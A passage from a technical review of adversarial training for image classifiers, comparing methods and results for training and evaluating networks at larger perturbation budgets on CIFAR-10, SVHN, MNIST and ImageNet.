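where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. As N and D grow, only E remains. With synthetic images as good as real ones, they estimate E at 0.48. Their conversion from loss to accuracy, 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L, then gives a ceiling of 89.8%. A second formula, which models the effect of poor synthetic data differently, gives an E of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into 86.8%. Both ceilings are well above the 73.71% of the best network they trained, and they estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The close match between 89.8% and the human figure could therefore be partly luck, although the existence of some ceiling fits with the people's errors.

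Two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels can't become identical if each is perturbed by less than 27/255, but people misclassify some test images perturbed by 8/255. Class separation therefore can't be used to find the budget at which labels start to change.

### Excessive invariance

Let s(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the correct answer for an image. If the breaking distance r(x) is smaller than s(x), the network is too sensitive, because some perturbation fools it while the original label is still correct. If r(x) is larger, the network is too invariant, because it keeps the original answer for an image that now belongs to another class. A network that always gave the correct answer would have r(x) = s(x) for every image, and its robustness curve would fall as perturbations became large enough to change the correct labels.

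A hypothetical example with one feature shows how robust accuracy can reward excessive invariance. The correct class is A when the feature is below 0.5 and B when it is above. Half the images are A's at 0.2, and half are B's at 0.9. With a test budget of 0.34, an attacker can raise the A's to 0.54 and lower the B's to 0.56.

| Classifier's threshold | Robust accuracy at 0.34 | Answer for an A raised to 0.54 |
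|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (correct) | 50% | B, which is right |
| 0.55 | 100% | A, which is wrong |

Adversarial training with a budget of 0.34 would favour the threshold of 0.55. The two classes are 0.7 apart, so by Yang and colleagues' theorem, a classifier with perfect robust accuracy exists at this budget. But that classifier is wrong about every A that the attacker raises above 0.5.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that this happens in real networks. They made small perturbations that changed the class human labellers gave an image but not the networks' answers. Some of the networks provably could not change their answers within that budget, which guaranteed a wrong answer on these images. They also found that defences against oversensitivity make networks less accurate on such images. They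 trace the problem to features in standard datasets that predict the label too robustly, like the feature in the example, which still separates the two groups after shifts large enough to change its meaning.

Training may introduce the same error directly. Bartoldson and colleagues applied the ten-step PGD attack they use in training to a test image labelled "horse", and the result can look like a dog. If the attack does this to a training image, ordinary adversarial training still teaches the network to classify the altered image as a horse. Oracle-aligned training, described in the next section, is meant to avoid this at large budgets.

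### Dividing a fall in accuracy

To determine how much of a drop in accuracy to attribute to the network, an evaluator has to ask people about the perturbed images. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, 19.02 points of the network's 26.29% error came from images in which the original class was still recognisable by their rule, and 7.27 points came from invalid images. Excluding the invalid images raised the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

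That correction can only raise the score, because the raters saw only the network's errors. Some of the 7,371 images that the network classified "correctly" may also have changed class, in which case the network was too invariant and its answer should count as an error. People should therefore check a sample of these images too. Even this check will miss many cases of excessive invariance, because ordinary attacks are designed to change the network's answer, whereas finding these cases requires changing the class while the network's answer stays the same.

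The evaluator should also show people the smallest perturbation found to make the classifier mislabel each image, along with the clean image to identify those that were unclear from the start. Suppose a classifier mislabels an image at 9/255 while it still clearly shows a horse, but an attack that uses the full 16/255 makes it look like a dog. The 9/255 perturbation is also allowed under the 16/255 budget, so the classifier fails at both budgets. If people saw only the 16/255 version, the evaluator would wrongly excuse that failure.

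As an invented example, suppose a network's robust accuracy on 1,000 images falls from 50% at 8/255 to 20% at 16/255. People look at the 300 newly misclassified images and see the original class in 240, another class in 40 and no clear class in 20. The 30-point fall then consists of 24 points of model failure, 4 points of changed labels and 2 points of doubtful cases. If people also see a different class in 30 of the 200 perturbed images still scored as correct, the network is wrong on those 30, and its true accuracy on the 200 is 85%.

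A second network trained at a larger budget can't replace the human raters. Durgule's Fashion-MNIST network trained at 0.2 still gave the original label for most images under attacks of that size, but this may be partly because it keeps the original label even when the perturbation changes the correct answer. Only people can judge how much of its 60-point lead over the network trained at 0.1 is an improvement.

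## Training with a larger budget

A developer who expects attacks of 16/255 can train at 16/255 instead of 8/255. The network usually resists those attacks better, but it misclassifies more unperturbed images, and some training methods fail altogether at that budget.

### The cost in clean accuracy and the gain in robustness

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, trained networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures with seven-step PGD at four budgets, as a baseline for a study of pictures altered so that networks can't learn from them. Clean accuracy was 88.31% after training at 2/255, 86.41% at 4/255, 80.59% at 8/255 and 60.15% at 16/255. Each additional 1/255 of training budget lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points between 4/255 and 8/255, and by about 2.6 points between 8/255 and 16/255. The paper gives no robust accuracy for these networks, so it doesn't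 show whether the larger budgets made them more robust.

Teymourian and colleagues report clean accuracy and accuracy under ten-step PGD for four single-step methods on CIFAR-10. One of them, MultiGrad, computes the gradient from several random starting points and changes only the pixels where all the gradients agree. Each cell lists clean accuracy first.

| Method | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
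|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 87.40% / 66.44% | 79.05% / 48.73% | 69.36% / 37.54% | 61.20% / 29.23% |
| SORA | 87.85% / 66.86% | 79.90% / 48.64% | 72.18% / 37.32% | 67.66% / 27.12% |
| MultiGrad | 87.56% / 66.49% | 80.62% / 43.33% | 73.50% / 36.65% | 74.87% / 0.00% |
| ATAS | 90.63% / 61.53% | 87.25% / 41.91% | 86.89% / 12.08% | 83.89% / 8.86% |

Teymourian and colleagues don't state the test budget for these results, but the numbers make sense only if they attacked each network at its own training budget. A network trained at 4/255 could hardly score 66% at 8/255, since even ten-step PGD training at 8/255 reaches only about 51% there. They also tested N-FGSM separately at five budgets, and interpolating linearly between the results at 5/255 and 9/255 gives about 48.6% at 8/255, close to the 48.73% here.

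Robust accuracy therefore falls along each row partly because the attack gets stronger. To measure the effect of the larger training budget, we need to compare it with training at 8/255 under the same attack. The five-budget test allows a rough comparison, again using linear interpolation between the measured points.

| Method | Test budget | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at the test budget | Change in robust accuracy | Change in clean accuracy |
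|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 12/255 | 32.0% | 37.5% | +5.5 | −9.7 |
| N-FGSM | 16/255 | 17.6% | 29.2% | +11.6 | −17.9 |
| SORA | 12/255 | 32.3% | 37.3% | +5.0 | −7.7 |
| SORA | 16/255 | 17.7% | 27.1% | +9.4 | −12.2 |
| ATAS | 12/255 | 21.6% | 12.1% | −9.5 | −0.4 |
| ATAS | 16/255 | 8.8% | 8.9% | +0.1 | −3.4 |

Training N-FGSM and SORA with the larger budget improves their accuracy against larger attacks but reduces their clean accuracy by more. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an attacker perturbs a share q of the images at 16/255 and leaves the others unchanged. Training N-FGSM at 16/255 then raises overall accuracy only if 11.6 · q > 17.9 · (1 − q), that is, if q is above about 61%. For SORA, the threshold is 57%. The larger budget would be worthwhile at a lower share for a developer who considers a successful attack much worse than an ordinary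 error.

The comparison omits MultiGrad because its results are inconsistent. It scores 43.33% at 8/255 in the first table but 43.64% at 9/255 in the five-budget test. These scores can't both be right for the same network under equally strong attacks.

Clean accuracy alone can make a failed training run look successful. When the training budget increases from 12/255 to 16/255, MultiGrad's clean accuracy rises slightly, but its robust accuracy drops to zero. At 16/255, ATAS has 83.89% clean accuracy, far higher than the other methods, but very little robustness to attacks of that size.

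### Why training fails at large budgets

A network can lower its adversarial loss by ignoring the image. With ten classes, a network that always gives each class a probability of 10% has a loss of −ln 0.1, or 2.30, on every image, and no attack can raise it. Suppose that early in training a network gives the correct class a probability of 40% on a clean image, for a loss of 0.92. An attack of 4/255 might reduce the probability to 20% and raise the loss to 1.61, which is still below 2.30. An attack of 16/255 might reduce it to 5% and raise the loss to 3.00. At the larger budget, moving towards a constant answer lowers the training loss, even if the network could have reached a much lower loss with more training.

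As the network gets closer to giving every image the same output, its gradients become weaker. PGD then has little gradient to follow, and the weight updates carry little information about what distinguishes the classes, so training can stay near this constant output for a long time.

A complete collapse of this kind is easy to detect, because clean and robust accuracy are equal. Teymourian and colleagues observed it on PathMNIST, a nine-class set of tissue microscope images, with AAER, a single-step method that penalises perturbations that lower the loss. In six of their ten settings, the network scored exactly 18.64% both on clean images and under PGD. They explain that such networks always return the most common class. The budget was only 8/255, so whether a budget is large depends on the dataset and the training method.

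Single-step methods can also suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which a network resists the training attack but not PGD. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) found in *Make Some Noise* that FGSM-RS failed at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 6/255 on SVHN. Teymourian and colleagues obtained 47.16% robust accuracy with the same method and architecture on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so other training details also affect the budget at which this overfitting begins.

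Part of the problem is how FGSM-RS combines its random start with the gradient step. It shifts each colour value by up to 8 levels either way, takes a step of 10 levels in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the total change to 8 levels. If the random shift is +6 and the step is also upwards, the total of 16 is clipped to 8, so only 2 levels of the step remain. With a larger upward shift, clipping would remove more of the step.

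De Jorge and colleagues introduced N-FGSM, which avoids this by leaving out the clipping. It treats the random shift as data augmentation and starts the attack from the noisy picture. They found that clipping at 8/255 greatly reduced robustness, and more so with stronger noise. Without clipping, they had to increase the noise to prevent collapse at larger budgets. A noise range of twice the training budget worked in most of their experiments, and N-FGSM still trains stably at 16/255 in the results above.

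More noise doesn't prevent collapse on every dataset. On PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues found that N-FGSM with its usual settings reached only 18.84% accuracy under PGD and 1.90% under AutoAttack. When they fixed the noise range at 16 levels and the test budget at 8/255, changing the length of the gradient step had opposite effects on the two datasets.

| Dataset | Step in training | Clean | PGD |
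|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 levels | 86.57% | 39.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 79.05% | 48.73% |
| PathMNIST | 4 levels | 85.16% | 37.08% |
| PathMNIST | 8 levels | 74.86% | 18.84% |
| PathMNIST | 16 levels | 35.94% | 1.15% |

The longer step lowers clean accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and PathMNIST. It increases robustness on CIFAR-10 but reduces it on PathMNIST, so a developer can't assume that a stronger training attack will make the network more robust.

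SORA tries to avoid the problem by shortening its step when the loss surface bends. It treats the loss along the attack direction as a parabola. Moving every colour value by α in the direction of its gradient changes the loss by about

α · Σ|g_j| + ½ · α² · c

where c is the curvature in that direction. If c is negative, the loss peaks at α = Σ|g_j| / |c|, and a longer step would make the attack weaker. Computing c directly would be expensive, so SORA estimates the bend from g′, the gradient at the perturbed picture, which training computes anyway:

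a = Σ sign(g_j) · g′_j / Σ|g_j|

step range = min( α_max, 0.02 / (1 − a) )

Here a is 1 if the slope has not changed, and a falls as the surface bends. If a is 1 or more, SORA uses α_max, which is twice the training budget. It smooths a over recent batches and then gives each colour value a random step between zero and this limit.

With a = 0.75, the formula gives 0.08, or about 20/255. At a training budget of 8/255, the range is capped at 16/255, so the bend has no effect. At 16/255, the cap rises to 32/255 and the range stays at about 20/255. SORA can therefore train on much smaller changes than its nominal budget suggests. That may be why, after training at 16/255, it has 6.5 points more clean accuracy than N-FGSM but 2.1 points less robust accuracy.

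### Features that several classes share

Even when training does not collapse, a larger budget can change what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) distinguishes features that belong to one class from those that several classes share. Cars and trucks both have wheels, for example, so wheels help the network tell either one from a frog but not from each other.

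To measure how much a network uses shared features, Wei and colleagues look at its last layer. The score for class i is a sum of contributions g_k(x) · W_ik, where g_k(x) is the strength of feature k in the picture and W_ik is the weight that class i gives it. For each class, they list these contributions and average the lists over perturbed test images of that class. They then compute the cosine similarity C_ij between the lists of every two classes:

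CAS = sum of max(C_ij, 0) over all i ≠ j

Class attribution similarity (CAS) has a maximum of 90, because ten classes give 90 terms when each pair counts twice. The table gives CAS, then robust accuracy, for an 18-layer network at three points in training on CIFAR-10. The best network is the one with the highest robust accuracy on test images. The accuracies again appear to be for attacks at each network's own training budget.

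| Point in training | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 passes through the data | 16.7 / 36.9% | 15.6 / 29.8% | 14.4 / 23.8% |
| Best network | 25.6 / 47.8% | 18.9 / 38.7% | 17.5 / 31.3% |
| End of training | 9.0 / 42.5% | 8.7 / 34.1% | 8.4 / 28.1% |

At the best point, the average similarity between classes is 0.28 after training at 8/255 and 0.19 after training at 16/255. Networks trained at larger budgets use shared features less from the start.

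The decline towards the end of training is called robust overfitting. Accuracy on perturbed training images keeps rising while accuracy on perturbed test images falls. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the loss of features that classes share. Once the training loss is low, a shared feature such as wheels becomes a disadvantage because it also raises the score of a wrong class. The network can reduce its training loss further by using features unique to each class, but these are less reliable on new images.

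Robust overfitting gets worse as the training budget grows to 8/255, then becomes milder at larger budgets. Robust accuracy falls by 5.3 points at 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. According to Wei and colleagues, networks trained at very large budgets have learned fewer shared features, so they have fewer to lose. The smaller decline therefore doesn't mean that training at 16/255 works better.

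They support the explanation with a model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. Every feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ in the classes that have it, and is zero elsewhere. The network gives weight w₁ to the unshared features and w₂ to the shared ones.

Take an image of class 1 and an attacker who wants class 2 to win. The feature that classes 1 and 2 share adds equally to both scores and cancels out. What remains is class 1's own feature and the one it shares with class 3. The attacker can lower each of these by ε and raise the two corresponding features of class 2 by ε, so each loses 2ε of its advantage. If the attacker aims for class 3 instead, the feature shared with class 2 matters. The attacker can choose whichever target leaves the weaker shared feature, and the average of the smaller of two such features is μ − σ/√π.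 The training loss therefore rewards each weight only under these conditions:

w₁ > 0 if 2ε < μ

w₂ > 0 if 2ε < μ − σ/√π

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, training drops the shared features at a budget of about 0.36 and the unshared ones at 0.5. This is too early for the shared features, because at ε = 0.4 a network that weights both kinds equally scores the correct class above a particular rival class on 71.4% of attacked images, compared with 65.5% for a network that uses only the unshared features. The training loss in this model is the average margin, not the share of images classified correctly.

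The experiments fit the model, but they don't prove that losing shared features causes the lower accuracy. CAS alone is a poor measure of robustness, because for all three budgets it is much higher after ten passes than at the end of training, while robust accuracy is lower. A direct test would have to change how much a network uses shared features while keeping the rest of its training the same.

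### Training slightly above the test budget

In the linear model with unlimited data, the best training budget is the test budget. Real networks don't always follow this rule. Durgule's Fashion-MNIST network trained at 0.2 was about two points more accurate under attacks of size 0.1 than the one trained at 0.1. Teymourian and colleagues provide more systematic evidence from tests of SORA at 8/255, in which they changed only the maximum step range.

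| Maximum step range | Values moved by more than 8 levels | CIFAR-10 clean / PGD | CIFAR-100 clean / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 levels | 38% | 83.97% / 45.70% | 58.41% / 24.63% |
| 16 levels | 50% | 79.84% / 48.70% | 54.06% / 26.29% |
| 20 levels | 60% | 75.87% / 49.36% | 50.98% / 27.05% |

The second column follows from SORA's random shift of up to 8 levels and assumes that training uses the whole step range, as it nearly always does on CIFAR-10. Increasing the range from 16 to 20 levels adds 0.7 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on CIFAR-100, but lowers clean accuracy by three to four points. The gain in robust accuracy is small but probably real, because Teymourian and colleagues tried nine combinations of SORA's other two settings at each range, and on both datasets every result at 20 levels was better than every result at 16.

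One possible reason is that networks resist attacks much better on training images than on new ones. The difference was 50 points in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. If a network fails on a test image a few levels earlier than on similar training images, training slightly beyond the test budget leaves room for that difference.

Doubling the training budget is too much for most of these methods. In the five-budget results, raising it from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers N-FGSM's accuracy at a test budget of 4/255 from 66.4% to about 65.2%, and SORA's from 66.9% to about 65.8%. Both methods also lose about eight points of clean accuracy.

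ATAS is an exception. When trained at 8/255, it reaches about 67.5% accuracy against attacks at 4/255, six points more than when trained at 4/255, and loses only 3.4 points of clean accuracy. ATAS takes shorter steps on images with large gradients, so its training perturbations may be too small at the nominal budget. If so, doubling the budget partly corrects this.

De Jorge and colleagues, however, report that other single-step methods do not benefit from simply making their attacks stronger. They attribute N-FGSM's success to the combination of strong noise and no clipping, rather than to the larger perturbations that result.

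Using more steps within the same budget also makes little difference. Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, compared two CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255, one with seven PGD steps of 2 levels and one with two steps of 8 levels. The seven-step network had 88.0% clean accuracy and 47.2% accuracy under 100-step PGD, and the two-step network had 88.2% and 46.2%. Two steps of 8 levels can move a colour value across its whole allowed range of 16 levels, and seven steps of 2 levels can move it 14. How far the training attack can move the pixels seems to matter more than how many steps it takes.

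### Softer labels

Ordinary adversarial training sets the target probability of the original class to 100%, however large the perturbation. At 16/255 this target can be wrong, because the perturbation may have changed the correct class. One remedy is to soften the label, for example by assigning 90% to the original class and dividing the rest among the others.

Softer labels also help the network keep shared features. In Wei and colleagues' model, label smoothing lets the network keep them at larger budgets, because raising another class's score is no longer purely a disadvantage. They also cite an increase in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48% with knowledge distillation, in which a second network supplies soft labels.

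Wang and Zhang call their method "bilateral" because it perturbs both the image and the label. They perturb the image with a single step towards the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. In the label, they take some probability from the correct class and divide it among the wrong classes, giving the least to that same class. A parameter β keeps the correct class at least β times as probable as any other. If β is 9 and the wrong classes share equally, the label gives the correct class 50% and each of the nine others about 5.6%.

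They report 63.7% accuracy under 100-step PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.2% for ordinary PGD training. This is not good evidence of an equally large gain in true robust accuracy, because they designed the method to make the loss gradients small, which they acknowledge can defeat gradient-based attacks. Soft labels also flatten the class probabilities, which can weaken ordinary PGD in the way described for reweighted training.

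Addepalli, Jain and colleagues developed a method specifically for large budgets, oracle-aligned adversarial training, which they presented in 2022 in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. The "oracle" is a human who judges what the perturbed image shows. The method raises the budget during training and then alternates between two kinds of attack:

1. The first attack raises the loss but pays a penalty for making the picture look different, as measured by LPIPS, which compares two pictures through the internal features of a trained network. The object should remain recognisable, so the network learns to keep its original answer.
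2. The second attack has no such penalty and may change what the picture shows. The training target is therefore a mixture of the network's predictions for the clean picture and for a perturbed one.

If the network rates a clean picture 80% horse and 10% dog, and the perturbed version 30% horse and 60% dog, an equal mixture of the two predictions gives a training target of 55% horse and 35% dog. The network still learns some resistance to the attack, but it is no longer trained to assign 100% probability to horse when the image resembles a dog.

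Addepalli and colleagues reported that their method had higher robust accuracy than PGD training and TRADES at both 8/255 and 16/255. During training, the method relies on LPIPS and the network's own predictions instead of human judgment. LPIPS only estimates how different two pictures look, and the predictions can be wrong about what the perturbed picture shows.

### Raising the budget gradually

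If large perturbations do most harm early in training, a developer can start with small ones. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé et al., 2025) studied this in networks that had been trained on clean images and were then trained against attacks while learning a new task. Networks that faced the full budget from the start learned the new task more slowly and never fully caught up. In the hardest cases, they hardly learned it at all.

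Epsilon-Scheduling first lets the network adapt to the new task, then raises the training budget to its final value. It changes only how training reaches that budget, so the final network still has to resist the full attack. The problem it addresses concerns networks with ordinary pretraining, and the benefit may be smaller for a network trained from scratch.

They judge the result by expected robustness, which summarises accuracy over a range of budgets instead of at one. If all budgets up to ε_max count equally, it is

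expected robustness = (1/ε_max) · (area under the robustness curve from 0 to ε_max)

Expected robustness counts clean accuracy and resistance to small attacks as well as accuracy at ε_max, and Ngnawé and colleagues report that their schedule consistently improves it. But the result depends on where the range ends. For the invented networks A and B from the first section, expected robustness up to 8/255 is 80% for both, because their curves are identical up to that point. Up to 16/255, it is 57.5% for A and 75% for B. A developer therefore has to extend the range past the training budget to find out whether a schedule helps there.

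## Training with varied budgets, and refusing doubtful inputs

Training at 16/255 requires the network to resist perturbations of that size on every image, including images that an attacker can turn into another class at 10/255. Some methods therefore vary the budget, either during the attack or from image to image. Others let the network refuse to answer when it is unsure, so an attacker has to make it confidently wrong.

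### Enlarging the budget until the attack succeeds

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, use the term "robustness cliff" for a sharp drop in robustness when the attacker's budget is slightly larger than the training budget. To avoid it, they train against a range of budgets. PGD starts on each training image with a small budget, ε_min. Every few steps, the budget grows by a factor γ:

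ε_next = γ · ε_now

The attack stops when it fools the network or has tried every budget up to ε_max. With ε_min = 2/255, γ = 1.5 and ε_max = 16/255, the budgets would be 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75, 10.1 and 15.2 levels. If an image has a breaking distance of 5 levels, a thorough attack stops at 6.75. If the network still classifies an image correctly after the attack at 10.1 levels, the attack also tries 15.2. The training budgets therefore rise as the network becomes more resistant. Wong and colleagues expect this to extend robustness past a single threshold without much harm from "impossible" adversarial examples.

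Their experiments don't show whether varying the training budget prevents the sharp drop in accuracy under larger attacks. They limit the Wasserstein distance between the original and perturbed pictures, which measures how much brightness the attacker moves and how far. A radius of 0.1 allows the attacker to move 10% of a picture's brightness by one pixel. On CIFAR-10, they trained with radii from 0.01 to 0.38, multiplying by 1.5 every five steps. The network had 80.69% clean accuracy and 76% accuracy at a radius of 0.1, compared with 94.7% and 3% for an ordinary network. But 0.1 is well within the training range, and they did not train a network at a fixed radius for comparison. On MNIST, they trained with radii up to 2.1 but tested attacks only up to 2.

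*Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) limits the loss that the training attack may cause instead of the size of the perturbation. A more robust network needs a larger perturbation to reach the same loss, so the budget again adjusts to the network. With a limit of 1.5, for example, the attack would stop once the probability of the correct class fell to about 22%. Such a limit could also keep a network from learning to ignore the image, because a constant answer would have a loss of 2.30, which is higher than the limit.

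### A separate budget for every image

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, store a budget for each training image and update it on every pass through the data. After a few passes at 8/255, they attack the image with a budget slightly larger than the stored one, and then with the stored one if the first attack succeeds. The results determine a candidate budget:

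- ε + γ if the network withstands the larger attack
- ε if it withstands only the attack at the stored budget
- ε − γ if it withstands neither

The new budget is 0.9 · ε + 0.1 · candidate. On CIFAR-10, γ is 1.9 levels, so if an image has a budget of 8 levels and the network still classifies it correctly under an attack of 9.9, its budget rises to 8.19. If the network misclassifies an image without an attack, the training loss uses the unperturbed image.

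The average budget settled at about 11/255. Balaji and colleagues show that many images with small budgets are ambiguous and look like another class after an attack of 16/255, while those with large budgets remain recognisable. Their evidence is a set of selected examples, without human ratings. The rule measures only how well the network resists attacks on a training image, so a clear picture also gets a small budget if small attacks make the network misclassify it.

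On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network trained with Balaji and colleagues' method had 87.26% clean accuracy, compared with 83.20% for one trained at a fixed 8/255. Under 1,000-step PGD at 8/255, its accuracy was 41.16%, compared with 42.36% for the fixed-budget network. They write that their method also does better than training at a fixed 2/255 or 8/255 at the larger test budgets in their plots. Its average training budget was about 11/255, so a network trained at a fixed 11/255 would have been a fairer comparison.

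They report results for larger attacks only on ImageNet, where the comparison network trained at a fixed budget of 16/255. The table shows results for a 50-layer network under 1,000-step PGD.

| Test budget | Fixed training budget of 16/255 | Per-image training budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 50.99% | 62.71% |
| 4/255 | 50.89% | 61.52% |
| 8/255 | 49.11% | 54.63% |
| 12/255 | 44.71% | 39.90% |
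| 16/255 | 35.82% | 22.72% |

Each attack had to push the picture towards one randomly chosen wrong class. Accuracy would be lower if the attacks could aim for any error, which is easier. By linear interpolation, per-image and fixed budgets give equal accuracy at an attack size of about 10/255, above which the fixed budget does better. The crossover is at about the same size for two deeper networks. Per-image budgets are therefore a poor choice for someone who mainly expects attacks of 16/255. If an attacker perturbs more than about 47% of the pictures at 16/255 and leaves the rest alone, the fixed budget gives higher overall accuracy.

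Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, try to increase the breaking distances directly. Their max-margin method minimises

sum over correctly classified images of max(0, d_max − r(x)) + β · (ordinary loss on misclassified images)

Here r(x) is the breaking distance, which the method tries to increase only up to d_max. The average of min(r(x), d_max) equals the area under the robustness curve from 0 to d_max, so the first term rewards robustness over that whole range instead of at one budget.

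The developer can't simply compute the gradient of r(x), because r(x) is the result of a search. Ding and colleagues prove that if a small enough training step lowers the loss at the smallest successful perturbation, it increases the breaking distance. As an invented example, suppose the best wrong class's score minus the correct class's score rises steadily along the attack direction, from −3 on the clean picture to 0 at 5 levels and 4 at 8 levels. The breaking distance is then 5 levels. Training at a fixed 8/255 might lower the 4 to 3 and leave the zero where it is. Lowering the value at 5 levels from 0 to −0.5 moves the zero further out.

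To find this point, they run PGD at an initial budget and keep only the direction of the resulting perturbation. A binary search along that direction then finds where the classifier's answer changes, looking further out if PGD failed and closer in if it succeeded. The true smallest perturbation may lie in another direction, so the search can overestimate the breaking distance. They then train with the ordinary cross-entropy loss at the point found, leaving out images whose breaking distance already exceeds d_max.

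Ding and colleagues report higher average accuracy across a range of test budgets on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also say their networks match the best networks trained with carefully chosen fixed budgets. This makes the method useful to a developer who doesn't know which budget to choose, but these results are not evidence of better resistance to a known large attack.

### Penalising large changes in the network's features

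A network trained at 8/255 may be nearly as good at 16/255 if the larger attack hardly changes its internal features. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) turn this idea into a bound in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. Let h(x) be the list of features that the network computes before its last layer, and suppose that the loss changes by at most c for each unit of distance between two such lists. If L(ε) is the average loss under the worst attack of size ε, then

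L(16/255) − L(8/255) ≤ c · V(16/255)

where V(ε), the variation, is the largest distance between the features of two perturbed versions of the same image within ε, averaged over images. To see why, take the worst perturbation at 16/255 and any perturbation of the same image within 8/255. Their features differ by at most that image's variation at 16/255, so their losses differ by at most c times as much. The loss of the second perturbation is no higher than the worst loss at 8/255.

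A developer who doesn't know the future attack can't compute its variation. Dai and colleagues therefore penalise the variation at the training budget:

training loss = L(ε_train) + λ · V(ε_train)

Penalizing feature variation at 8/255 does not by itself guarantee anything at 16/255, because a deep network's features can change little up to 8/255 and sharply just beyond it. If the features were linear in the pixels, doubling the budget would exactly double the variation, so keeping it small at 8/255 would also keep it small at 16/255. Dai and colleagues report that the penalty can improve accuracy against attacks not used in training.

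When a new attack appears after training, a developer can also fine-tune the existing network on it. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) find that plain fine-tuning reduces robustness to the old attacks. To counter this, they penalise how far attacks move the network's class scores, both in initial training and during fine-tuning. They report better robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet, with little extra training time.

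Fine-tuning at a uniform budget of 16/255 can lower accuracy at 8/255, even though the larger budget includes all the perturbations allowed by the smaller one. This happens if, under 8/255 attacks, the network starts to misclassify images that it previously classified correctly.

### Making the network unsure about attacked images

Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to be confident in the original class up to the edge of the training budget. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that this confidence is hard to extend meaningfully beyond the budget, because larger perturbations can eventually turn the image into one of another class. Their method, CCAT, instead teaches the network to lose confidence as the perturbation grows. If its confidence stays low beyond the training budget, the system can use that low confidence to reject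 inputs with larger perturbations.

For a perturbation δ and K classes, the training target is a mixture of the correct label and a uniform distribution:

target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class)

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε_train))^ρ

Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, so the target falls quickly as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is 100% without a perturbation, about 41% at a tenth of the training budget and just over 10% at half of it. Training minimises the cross-entropy between this target and the network's output on half of each batch. The other half consists of clean images with their ordinary labels, so the network still learns the classes.

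CCAT avoids a conflict in ordinary adversarial training. Suppose there are only two images, one from each class, and the attacker can turn either into the other. Ordinary adversarial training then uses both labels as targets for the same image, and the best network misclassifies the rarer class even without an attack. CCAT uses the correct label as the target for a clean image and an even split between the two labels for an attacked one. The combined target for each image still favours the correct label, so clean error can be zero.

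At test time, the program rejects an image if the network's highest class probability is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues choose the threshold using only separate clean images, so that at least 99% of the correctly classified ones pass. On SVHN, this gives a threshold of about 0.6.

An ordinary PGD attack is a poor test of such a system. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class 5% and spreads the other 95% over nine wrong classes, while another gives the correct class 30% and a single wrong class 65%. The ordinary loss is 3.00 for the first and 1.20 for the second, so PGD prefers the first. But at a threshold of 0.6, the program rejects the first and accepts the second as a confident mistake. Stutz and colleagues therefore attack by maximising the highest probability of any wrong class:

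max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ max over k ≠ y of p_k(x + δ) ]

They also use this attack in training. For testing, they combine seven kinds of attack with many restarts and keep the most confident mistake on each image. The table gives the error rates at the 99% threshold. The comparison network was also trained on half clean and half perturbed images and can also reject inputs. Border attacks can set every pixel in a thin frame around the image to any value but cannot change the rest.

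| Dataset | Attack | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 (training budget) | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 100.0% | 11.9% |
| MNIST | Border of 2 pixels | 73.7% | 0.2% |
| SVHN | 0.03 (training budget) | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN | 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| SVHN | Border of 3 pixels | 33.6% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 (training budget) | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
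| CIFAR-10 | Border of 3 pixels | 78.7% | 66.1% |

On MNIST, the error of ordinary adversarial training rises from almost zero at a budget of 0.3 to 100% at 0.4, while CCAT's rises by only 4.5 points. CCAT's advantage also grows with the budget on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, CCAT gives almost no protection against the larger ℓ∞ attack. Even at the training budget, attacks find errors that the network accepts on 68.4% of images, so it has not learned to lower its confidence reliably on attacks of that size. TRADES, on a larger network, has an error of 81.0% at a budget of 0.06.

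The border attack uses an extreme budget map, with a frame that covers about 27% of an MNIST image and 34% of a CIFAR-10 image. Although the MNIST border carries hardly any information, the adversarially trained network misclassifies 73.7% of the digits under this attack, so a network can depend heavily on pixels it doesn't need.

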